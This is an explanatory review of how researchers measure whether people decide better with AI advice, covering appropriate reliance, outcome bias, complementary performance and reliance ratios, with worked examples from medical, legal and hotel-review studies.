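# Measuring whether people decide better with AI: complementary performance, appropriate reliance and decision quality

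## What is being measured when a person decides with AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. Banks use it for loans, employers for hiring, courts for bail and hospitals for diagnosis. People and AI systems both make mistakes, and the usual reason for keeping a person involved is that someone who can spot the system's mistakes should do better than the system alone. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether this happens. Whether the results support a claim like "people decide better with AI" depends on what the researchers measure, and they have measured different things.

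For example, a radiologist reading a mammogram thinks a shadow on the image is harmless, which is her *unaided judgment*. The software marks the shadow as suspicious, which is the *advice*. She looks again and sends the patient for a biopsy, which is her *final decision*. The biopsy finds cancer. This result is the *ground truth*, against which researchers score the other three.

The unaided judgment is the hardest of these to measure. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines AI-advised decision-making as a process in which the AI makes a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and the person then makes the final decision. This definition doesn't require the person to form a view before seeing the recommendation. If the AI's mark is on the screen when the radiologist opens the image, her unaided judgment is what she would have decided without it, which nobody observes.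 Some experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice (a sequential protocol), while others show the advice from the start (a concurrent protocol).

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) defines the basic terms for what a person does with AI advice. *Adherence* means that the final decision matches the advice, *override* means that it differs, and *reliance* covers both. In a yes-or-no task, adhering to right advice or overriding wrong advice gives a correct decision, and the other two combinations give a wrong one. With more than two possible answers, overriding wrong advice can still give a wrong decision, because the person may pick another wrong answer.

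*Appropriate reliance* is most commonly defined as following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. The terms for failing to do this are less settled. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use *over-reliance* for accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* for rejecting correct advice, so the terms apply to single cases. Schoeffer and colleagues use the same terms for overriding too few or too many recommendations, which describes a rate. The same person can rely on AI appropriately under one usage and not under the other. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 scans and a radiologist follows it 90 times. Her rate looks perfect, but she may have overridden ten right labels and followed all ten wrong ones. She would then have made 80 correct decisions and 20 errors, the most errors possible at that rate.

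Adherence also differs from influence. If the radiologist already suspected cancer and the software agreed, her decision matches the advice even though the advice didn't change it. Raees and Papangelis object to using agreement with the AI as a measure because it leaves out whether the person was right to begin with and how the advice affected their decision.

Trust is an attitude toward the system, whereas reliance is behavior that an observer can record. Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire. A person may highly trust a system that tends to agree with her without ever having assessed its advice, and a person who distrusts a system may still have to rely on it. Schoeffer and colleagues add that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence come into play. A radiologist with sixty scans left and an hour to read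 them may accept labels from software that she would rate poorly on any questionnaire. All 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured reliance through behavior, and 20 also collected subjective ratings. Collecting ratings is reasonable, but a higher trust score is weak evidence that people followed the AI more often, and even weaker evidence that they followed it when it was right.

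### Correct, close or sound

After collecting the final decisions, a researcher has to judge which were good. A decision can be *correct*, meaning that it matches the ground truth. It can have high *graded quality*, meaning that it scores well on a scale such as cost, profit, size of error or points on a rubric. It can also be *sound*, meaning that it was a good choice given what the person could know at the time, regardless of the outcome.

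A sound decision can still be incorrect and lead to a bad outcome. Suppose that a certain kind of shadow turns out to be cancer in 2 percent of patients. A biopsy does one unit of harm to every patient, in pain, worry and risk of complications. Waiting six months does no harm to a healthy patient and 20 units of harm to a patient with cancer. The expected harm of waiting is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units, against 1 for the biopsy, so waiting is the sound choice. But one patient in fifty has cancer. For that patient, the decision to wait is incorrect and does 20 units of harm, where a biopsy would have done 1.

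A trainee might diagnose cancer by tossing a coin, without ever opening the image. If the patient does have cancer, his answer is correct and also gets full marks on a graded score that depends only on the answer, even though nothing about his decision was sound.

Correctness can also be too coarse a measure. Suppose two readers estimate the width of a tumor that measures 10 millimeters. One writes 11 and the other 25. If only the exact figure counts, both are scored as wrong, although one missed by 1 millimeter and the other by 15.

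Luck averages out over many cases. Over a few hundred scans, the coin-tossing trainee will be right about half the time, and his record will show it. An experimenter with enough trials can therefore use accuracy, the share of correct decisions, as a rough guide to whether people are deciding soundly, provided that all mistakes do about the same harm. When they don't, the worse policy can have the higher accuracy. If the risk of cancer in the example rises to 10 percent, waiting for all of 100 patients is correct 90 times and causes 10 × 20 = 200 units of harm. A biopsy for all of them is correct only 10 times but causes 100 units.

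### Good decisions and good outcomes

The distinction between a decision and its result is old. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes a complaint from Antoine Arnauld's logic of 1662 that people blame an agent who acted wisely for harm that came about by chance. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, did the most to build a profession on the distinction, and he warned against confusing the quality of an outcome with the quality of the decision. According to Stanford MS&E's *Engineering good decisions*, a memorial article by former students and colleagues, a participant in a General Electric seminar asked Howard whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste, and Howard said it could. He later coined the name "decision analysis" for applying decision theory to such problems, and used it in the title of a 1966 paper. The distinction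 is still a theme of *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, the textbook he wrote with Ali Abbas.

Decision analysts therefore judge a decision by how the person made it. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* lists six requirements, none of which concerns the outcome. The person must be clear about the problem, know what she wants, have good options, have the relevant facts, reason well from them, and be ready to carry out her choice. The foundation's example of a bad decision that turned out well is a person who saves nothing for years, then receives an inheritance the day before a tree falls on her car.

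The psychologist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, described a decision in 1984 as a bet whose quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Poker players use the word "resulting" for the mistake of calling a play bad because it lost the hand. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transportation leaders, describes the correct play as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51 percent. This definition is slightly wrong because it leaves out the stakes. At a 10 percent risk of cancer, a biopsy is the sound choice even though it finds nothing nine times in ten.

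Edwards called this a very familiar elementary point. Baron and Hershey wanted to know how familiar it was outside the profession. They recognized that outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision, since a disaster is some reason to suspect carelessness if an observer does not know what the decision-maker knew. So they gave participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had, plus the outcome, and looked for *outcome bias*, a difference in how people rate the same decision depending on how it turned out.

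In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The average rating of that decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven still tended to rate decisions higher when the outcome was good.

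In medical cases, participants might suspect that the physician knew something more, so another experiment used money and a fair roulette wheel. Participants rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30. Choosing an 80 percent chance of $300 over a certain $200 received an average rating of 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. The gamble's result also affected ratings of the choice to take the certain $200, which averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

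Of these experiments, the last, with 111 students, is the strongest evidence against the idea that people judge reasoning when they can see it. A fellow student chose twice between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery" deck with unknown proportions of red and black, and each red card won money for both the student and the participant. In some conditions the student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched. Switching after a loss was good reasoning, because the black card was evidence of a bad deck, but switching after a win was poor reasoning. Yet when the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide for them and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

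These were small groups of students at one university, and in all but the last experiment the same people rated both versions of a case, so they could see what was varying. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The bias is real, at least for this scenario. But nearly everyone who was asked in the original experiments agreed that outcomes should not count, while only 44 of the online participants did. Those 44 still rated successes higher (1.71 against 0.96), but most of the other participants openly endorsed taking outcomes into account, so their ratings followed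 their own standard.

In studies of AI advice, someone who knows how a case ended is therefore a poor judge of how sound the decision was. A panel rating a radiologist's reasoning should do so before it sees the biopsy result.

### Two meanings of "decision quality", and two questions

"Decision quality" now means different things in neighboring literatures. Schoeffer and colleagues use it for any metric calculated from correct and wrong decisions, mainly accuracy, while decision analysts use it to mean how sound a decision is. By the first definition, the trainee's lucky coin toss counts as a success, and the decision to wait on a 2 percent risk counts as a failure if the patient has cancer. A decision analyst would judge both cases the other way. So a finding that a tool "improves decision quality" may mean only that people got more answers right, which is often worth knowing but doesn't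 show much about how they reached them.

Reliance can also be judged either by its outcome or by the policy behind it. A radiologist who cannot judge a shadow herself acts sensibly when she follows software with an excellent record, even if the software turns out to be wrong. By the common definition, however, her reliance is inappropriate in that case. Fok and Weld argue that the term "appropriate reliance" has become overloaded. They propose "outcome-graded" reliance when the test is whether the advice was right, and "strategy-graded" reliance when the test is whether following it was a good policy.

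Most of the measures in use assess either whether the person and AI did better together or whether the person followed the right advice. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. Suppose a radiologist working alone gets 70 of 100 scans right and the AI gets 80. If she accepts every AI label, she also gets 80, ten more than she would alone, but she has followed all 20 wrong labels. If she instead overrides 14 labels, of which 10 were wrong and 4 were right, she gets 76 + 10 = 86 scans right. This is more than she or the AI would get alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*. Her reliance was still far from appropriate, since she followed the other 10 wrong labels and rejected 4 right ones.

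## Comparing the team with the person alone and the AI alone

The radiologist who read 70 of 100 scans correctly alone, and 86 with the help of an AI that scores 80, did better than both baselines. To state this test for any task, researchers usually count what went wrong. A *loss* is zero for a perfect decision and grows as the decision gets worse. It can be 1 for a wrong label, or the number of dollars by which a price estimate misses. Averaging the losses over all cases gives one figure each for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. According to Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, complementary performance holds when

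team loss < min(human loss, AI loss).

This definition comes from a 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues. The radiologist and the AI meet it because their loss as a team is 0.14, lower than the radiologist's alone (0.30) and the AI's alone (0.20).

*Augmentation* requires only that the team's loss is lower than the unaided human's. If the AI had helped the radiologist reach 76, it would have augmented her, but the hospital would have had fewer errors by using the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accept augmentation as a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. Elsewhere, comparing the team only with the unaided person ignores the hospital's option of using the AI alone.

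### Why the stricter test needs more data

A team's lead over its better member is smaller than its lead over the weaker one, so it takes more cases to detect. The radiologist and the AI together score 86, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 70 for the radiologist alone. If each score comes from a separate sample of scans, telling 86 from 80 takes about six times as many scans as telling 86 from 70.

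When the person and the AI are about equally good, the researcher has to show that the team beats each of them. If each comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain, the chance that both succeed is lower, and would be 64 percent if the comparisons were independent.

Choosing the higher of two estimated scores also inflates the baseline. Suppose a reader and an AI would each be right 80 percent of the time in the long run. On 100 scans, each score will typically be about 4 points above or below 80, and the higher of the two will average about 82. A team whose true accuracy is 81 percent is better than both, but on average it will score about a point below that baseline.

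### When the average team wins and every team loses

Averages over people can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose an AI scores 73. Half the people score 62 alone and 72 with the AI, and the other half score 80 alone and 78 with it. The average person scores 71 and the average team 75, so the average team beats both the average person and the AI. But no single team beats its better member, since everyone in the weaker half would have done better by leaving the decision to the AI, and everyone in the stronger half by ignoring it.

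This is complementary performance in the population without complementary performance in any individual. The population test compares the teams' average of 75 with the better of the two averages for working alone, which is 73. The individual test compares each team with its own better member, and those better members average (73 + 80) / 2 = 76.5. The better of two averages cannot exceed the average of the better scores, so the population test is never the harder one. The population passes whenever every team beats its better member, but it can also pass when they don't. An employer here could get 76.5 without any teamwork by replacing the weaker half of the people with the AI and letting the stronger half work alone.

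The individual test requires scoring the same people with and without the AI, over many cases. With only 15 cases, the score of someone who is right 75 percent of the time will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so the experimenter often can't tell whether the person or the AI is better.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) warn in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a gain on a whole dataset can mask losses in a subgroup. For example, a radiologist and her software could do better together overall than either would alone, but worse than the software alone on younger women.

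### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, each of which had to be peer-reviewed and to report the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions, so there were 370 results in total. Some experimenters had measured accuracy and others error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

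On average, teams of a person and an AI did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

The results varied so much that −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular tool. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that real differences between results, rather than chance, account for 97.7 percent of the variation in the stricter comparison and 93.8 percent for augmentation.

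The results varied most with whether people or the AI were better alone. When people were better, teams beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, teams fell short of it by 0.54, even though they improved on people alone by 0.74. One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and teams 69 percent. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and teams 90 percent.

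Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler possible explanation is that the person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. Someone who mostly keeps her own answers, and changes them only when the advice is convincing, will usually score somewhat higher than she would alone. That is enough for complementary performance if she was already better than the AI, but it is only augmentation if she was worse. The pooled scores fit both explanations, and telling them apart requires a count of which advice people followed.

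Team performance also depended on the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, as in about 85 percent of the results, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams did better by 0.19, but this estimate is based on only 34 results and is not statistically significant (interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no detectable difference on average. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, too few to tell whether that works better.

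The sample ends in mid-2023, so its AI systems are far behind current ones. It also excludes tasks that the person or the AI couldn't do alone, where a team might be most useful. Publication bias is less of a worry, because journals would be more likely to publish gains than the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

### How much a team could gain, and how much it does

When a team fails the test, there may have been nothing to gain, or the team may have missed what there was. Hemmer and colleagues separate these possibilities. Their *complementarity potential* is the loss of the better member alone, which is as much as a perfect team could remove. The *complementarity effect* is what the team does remove:

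effect = min(human loss, AI loss) − team loss.

They also divide the potential into two parts. When the AI is better overall, *inherent* potential is what the team would gain by using the person's answer in every case where it beats the AI's, which is the average of max(0, AI loss − human loss) over all cases. *Collaborative* potential is the loss that would remain, the average of min(human loss, AI loss). The team can reduce this remaining loss only by finding a better answer than either member gave alone.

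In Hemmer and colleagues' example of 25 cases, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15, including 5 that both get wrong. The potential is 13 errors. The person has the right answer to 8 of them, which is the inherent part, and the other 5 are the collaborative part. Suppose the team makes 9 errors, so the effect is 4, or 31 percent of the potential. The team adopts 3 of the person's 8 right answers and solves 3 of the 5 cases that both got wrong alone, but it gets 2 cases wrong that the AI alone got right. Hemmer and colleagues subtract those 2 cases from the collaborative effect, which is therefore 3 − 2 = 1. A team that solved one case that both got wrong alone, and lost none that the AI had right, would have the same collaborative effect, so the two counts are worth reporting separately.

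A person and an AI system could do better together than either does alone because they make different mistakes. They may have different information or process the same information differently. Hemmer and colleagues ran one experiment on each of these two differences. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer.

| Average error and its parts | House prices, no photo | House prices, photo | Images, ordinary AI | Images, complementary AI |
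|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Share of it realized | 34% | 45% | 58% | 89% |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 | −1.8 points | −9.9 points |
| Total effect | $2,985 | $15,071 | 1.9 points | 12.1 points |

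In the experiment on information, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI knew each house's street, city, size and number of rooms. About half the participants also saw a photo, which the AI didn't have. Even with the photo, people alone did much worse than the AI, but their teams with the AI beat it by $15,071. So a person who is much less accurate than the AI can still contribute if she knows something it doesn't. The photo also raised the share of the inherent potential that teams realized from 34 to 45 percent.

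Without the photo, the average team's error was $2,985 lower than the AI's, which meets the definition of complementary performance but could easily be due to chance. Hemmer and colleagues treated the AI's error on the 15 houses as a fixed number in these tests. This is reasonable for a claim about those houses, but it leaves out the chance variation from which 15 they drew, which matters for a claim about houses in general.

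In the experiment on capability, 144 people sorted 15 distorted images into 16 categories with help from one of two AIs, each of which got 4 of the 15 wrong. The researchers had trained one AI to do well on images that people find hard, even if that meant missing easier ones. Teams with this complementary AI made errors on 14.6 percent of images, compared with 24.7 percent for teams with the ordinary one. Two AIs with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much they help people, and testing each AI alone would not reveal this difference.

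The size of that gain depends partly on how the researchers chose the images. On the full test set, the complementary AI had a higher error rate than the ordinary one, 33.75 percent against 26.66 percent. But the researchers selected 15 images on which the two AIs had equal scores and made different mistakes, and a hospital or bank can't choose its cases this way.

The collaborative effect was negative in all four groups. In the house task, people tended to choose a price between their own estimate and the AI's, so when the AI's estimate was closer, they moved the answer away from the true price. In the image task, they rejected some of the AI's correct labels, and did so more often with the AI that also mislabeled easy images.

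Both experiments test the population rather than the individual. Hemmer and colleagues compared every team with the AI alone because the AI was more accurate than the average participant. In the image task, the average participant was only about three points behind the AI, so some participants were probably more accurate than the AI, and this baseline was too low for them.

### Law students reviewing default judgments

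In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant with the language model GPT-4.1 and tested it on real court files. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the court can rule for the debt collector by default, but only if the collector's papers meet certain legal requirements. The Los Angeles court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check the papers. The assistant judges whether a case meets each requirement and cites the relevant passages.

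In one study, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case. Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant judged correctly 5.3 percentage points more often, and they took 25.9 percent less time. Both differences are statistically significant, so the evidence for augmentation is good.

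To compare the team with the AI as well, Worledge and colleagues calculate an *amplification multiplier*:

(team accuracy − human accuracy) / |AI accuracy − human accuracy|.

The AI was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, so a multiplier of 1 means the team matched the AI, and a value above 1 means it beat both the AI and the unaided students. A value between 0 and 1 means augmentation only, where the team beat the unaided students but not the AI.

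| Requirement | Student with AI | Student alone | AI alone | Multiplier | Defects in 204 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 32 |
| Balance of the debt | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 14 |
| Debtor's address | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.88 | 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 6 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 3.00 | 0 |
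| Sworn declaration | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Request consistent with complaint | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 18 |

The team beat the AI on six of the seven requirements, but its average lead over all seven was only about one point. Worledge and colleagues did not find this lead statistically significant. The multiplier makes it look larger than it is because it divides by the AI's small lead over unaided students. For agreement to the debt, the multiplier is 3.00 because the team got about six more reviews right than unaided students did, while the AI got two more right. If the AI had been worse than the students, the scale would also have changed meaning, because any value above 0 would then have indicated complementary performance.

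Accuracy is also a weak measure here because defects were rare, and two requirements had none. A reviewer who approved everything would have been right about 94 percent of the time, as often as the students with the assistant and more often than the AI, but would have missed all 89 defects. The assisted students caught about 75 of them and the unaided students about 67, so comparing accuracies understates how much the assistant helped. The formula for complementary performance works with any loss function, and a court would want one that counts a missed defect as worse than an unnecessary second check.

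### How strong models move the baseline

In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better member, and AI is now much better than people at some tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of MAI-DxO in *Science*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described the system a year earlier. It works toward a diagnosis step by step, as a doctor does, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) gives the scores in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The AI correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 22 percent without reference materials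 and 36 percent with textbooks and web search. On emergency admissions, the AI scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

These scores provide both baselines for testing complementary performance, the AI alone and physicians without it, but none is for a physician working with the AI. To pass the test, a team would have to outscore the AI alone. A physician who reached 70 percent with the AI's help would have almost doubled her own score but would still be 13 points behind the AI.

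She would also have little to add, because the AI misses only 17 cases in 100. If she were right on 36 percent of those, as she is on the hard cases in general, her answers could add at most 6 points. The true figure is probably lower, since the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too. On the same assumption, the AI would be right and she would be wrong in 53 cases in 100. To do better than the AI alone, she would have to keep her own answer in the 6 cases where only she is right and almost never in the 53.

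The human baseline can also change. Access to textbooks and the web raised the physicians' score by 14 points. 박 also relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians in the test were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Specialists would probably score higher and might be right on more of the cases that the AI misses.

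According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), Microsoft now plans a test at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's recommendations with those of physicians. This would bring the two baselines closer to real practice, but a test of complementary performance would also need physicians who decide with the system's advice. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language model* (2025) describes an experiment with such a group, in which twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases with help either from search engines and standard medical resources or from AMIE, a language model specialized for diagnosis. Those with AMIE produced more comprehensive lists of possible diagnoses than those without it.

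### Objections to complementary performance as a goal

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementary performance is the wrong standard for judging a human–AI team. It is relative, so a team can pass with very poor results. If a person is right 30 percent of the time, the AI 35 percent and the team 40 percent, the team has achieved complementary performance but is still too inaccurate to use. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, even though a person who follows it will always be right. The test is also pass-or-fail, so a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, and it doesn't measure the work that went into the gain. And because it requires knowing the correct answer, it can't help a physician decide whether to follow the advice in front of her.

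Some of these objections concern how researchers use the formula more than the formula itself. Hemmer and colleagues' complementarity effect already measures the size of the gain, and a loss function can account for more than errors, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge. But changing the loss function doesn't solve the problem that the comparison is relative. A report of complementary performance therefore needs to include the scores for the team, the person alone and the AI alone.

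Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementary performance as one piece of evidence about whether a way of working is reliable. In their view, a patient, manager or regulator has a reason to accept a team's conclusions if the team has beaten both the person alone and the AI alone, over time and after software updates. They should also ask whether the task is well defined, whether anyone has validated the method under the conditions in which people use it, and whether the organization trains its staff and monitors errors. Ferrario and colleagues think a team can be reliable without complementary performance, and that regulators shouldn't require it.

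They also propose to subtract the cost of a gain:

net gain = min(human loss, AI loss) − team loss − λ × cost.

Here λ is the smallest reduction in loss that would justify one unit of cost, such as a minute of someone's time. The organization has to choose λ, and the answer may depend heavily on that choice. Their example is a forensic examiner who uses software to help compare voices on recordings. She and the software usually agree, so working together adds little accuracy, while every extra check takes time and requires documentation that will hold up in court.

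In the default judgment study, students with the assistant spent a little over four minutes on each case. Over 204 reviews, they made about 15 more correct judgments than the AI alone, if that small lead is real. That is roughly an hour of a reviewer's time for each additional correct judgment, which might be worth it when a mistake can cost someone part of their wages. A court that can't let software decide alone has to pay for a reviewer anyway, so the relevant comparison for it is with unaided students, who were slower and less accurate.

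## Separating reliance on right advice from reliance on wrong advice

Whether a person and an AI together outperform each of them alone depends on whose answer prevails when they disagree, and the overall rate of agreement doesn't show this. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyzes data from radiologists who classified knee lesions on MRI scans, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. Their final answers matched the AI's in 71 percent of 1,548 decisions, but in 94 percent of those matches they had given the same answer before seeing the advice. They initially disagreed with the AI 507 times and switched to its answer in only 67 of those cases.

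Much of the agreement between a person and an AI is coincidence. If each is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of them without seeing each other's answers. For this reason, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to measuring reliance from the advice and the final decision alone. They also see an ethical difference between a physician who drops a right diagnosis because of wrong advice and one who would have made the same mistake without it.

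### Eight patterns and two ratios

The unaided judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight patterns. In pattern 011, for example, the person was wrong at first, but the advice and the final decision were right. Campagner and colleagues take these patterns from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) and count them in seven clinical studies. The seven include the knee study and *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from 504 video clips.

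| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Person and AI wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Person and AI wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person wrong, rejected right advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person wrong, switched to right advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person right, switched to wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person right, rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
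| 110 | Person and AI right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | All three right | 947 | 6,464 |

Schemmer and colleagues use only the four patterns in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. When the AI confirms the person's answer and she keeps it, nobody can tell which of the two she relied on. When both are wrong and the final decision is right, they regard the result as collaboration rather than reliance. They calculate two ratios from the remaining patterns:

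relative AI reliance = 011 / (010 + 011)

relative self-reliance = 101 / (100 + 101).

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice in which the person switched. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice in which the person kept their judgment. In the knee study, these were 46/284 (16 percent) and 202/223 (91 percent). In the endoscopy study, they were 827/1,078 (77 percent) and 954/1,494 (64 percent). The radiologists in the knee study resisted wrong advice much more often than the endoscopists did, but they also rejected right advice in most cases where their first judgment was wrong. They scored 77 percent with the AI, against 80 percent for the AI alone. The endoscopists gave up a right answer more than a third of the time when the advice was wrong, but still scored 80 percent with the AI, compared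 with 77 percent on their own and 73 percent for the AI alone.

Neither ratio means much without the other. Someone who always ignores the AI's advice has a relative self-reliance of 100 percent and a relative AI reliance of 0 percent, and someone who always follows it has the reverse.

The ratios also change the assessment of the radiologist in the earlier example, who reached 86 out of 100 by overriding 14 labels and followed ten wrong ones. If she would have made the same ten mistakes alone, then she kept her own answer in all 10 cases where only she was right, and switched to the AI's answer in 16 of the 20 where only it was right. Her ratios would then be 100 and 80 percent, and the ten wrong labels wouldn't count against her.

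### What the ratios show in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the AI's answer. The AI was right on 86 percent of reviews in general, but the researchers chose a sample on which it was right half the time, to get enough wrong advice to study. For half the participants, the software also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's answer.

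The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 percent (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9 to 69.5 percent). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that would have lowered self-reliance significantly. The evidence for this is weak, because their data are also consistent with a fall in self-reliance of as much as 10 points, about the size of the gain in relative AI reliance.

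They also read the 71.9 percent without highlighting as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But those participants switched to the AI's answer in 29.6 percent of cases when it was right and 28.1 percent when it was wrong, so they were mostly keeping their own answers whatever the advice. Measuring how well people tell right advice from wrong, separately from their general tendency to follow advice, requires signal detection methods, which the next section covers.

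Other experiments also show why both measures are needed. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares explanations that show examples with explanations that point to features of the case. Examples produced higher relative AI reliance than features alone, by between 0.3 and 32.9 percentage points. They also produced lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, by between 1.0 and 24.6 points, which a researcher who measured only relative AI reliance would have missed.

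In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People followed advice more often with explanations, but the increase did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and they corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without (40.0 percent). The overall rate can rise when most advice is right and people follow all advice a little more often.

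In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people practice finding mistakes in an AI's advice and explanations before using it to judge hotel reviews. In an experiment with 234 participants, the practice made people rely on the AI less but not more appropriately. The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led participants to underestimate it.

Each ratio uses only a fraction of the cases. In the hotel review experiment, a participant who was right about half the time had roughly four cases for each ratio, so changing one answer could move her score on that ratio by about 25 percentage points. The ratios also require participants to answer before they see the advice, which may make them less willing to change their answers.

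### Three meanings of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten experiments take what the reviewers call the *traditional* view, which compares the final decision with the advice and ignores the unaided judgment. Ten take the *appropriateness* view, which uses Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. The other two take Cabitza and colleagues' *dominance* view, which assesses whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision and names all eight patterns.

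Researchers use conflicting names for the case where a person replaces their own wrong answer with the AI's right one. It is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

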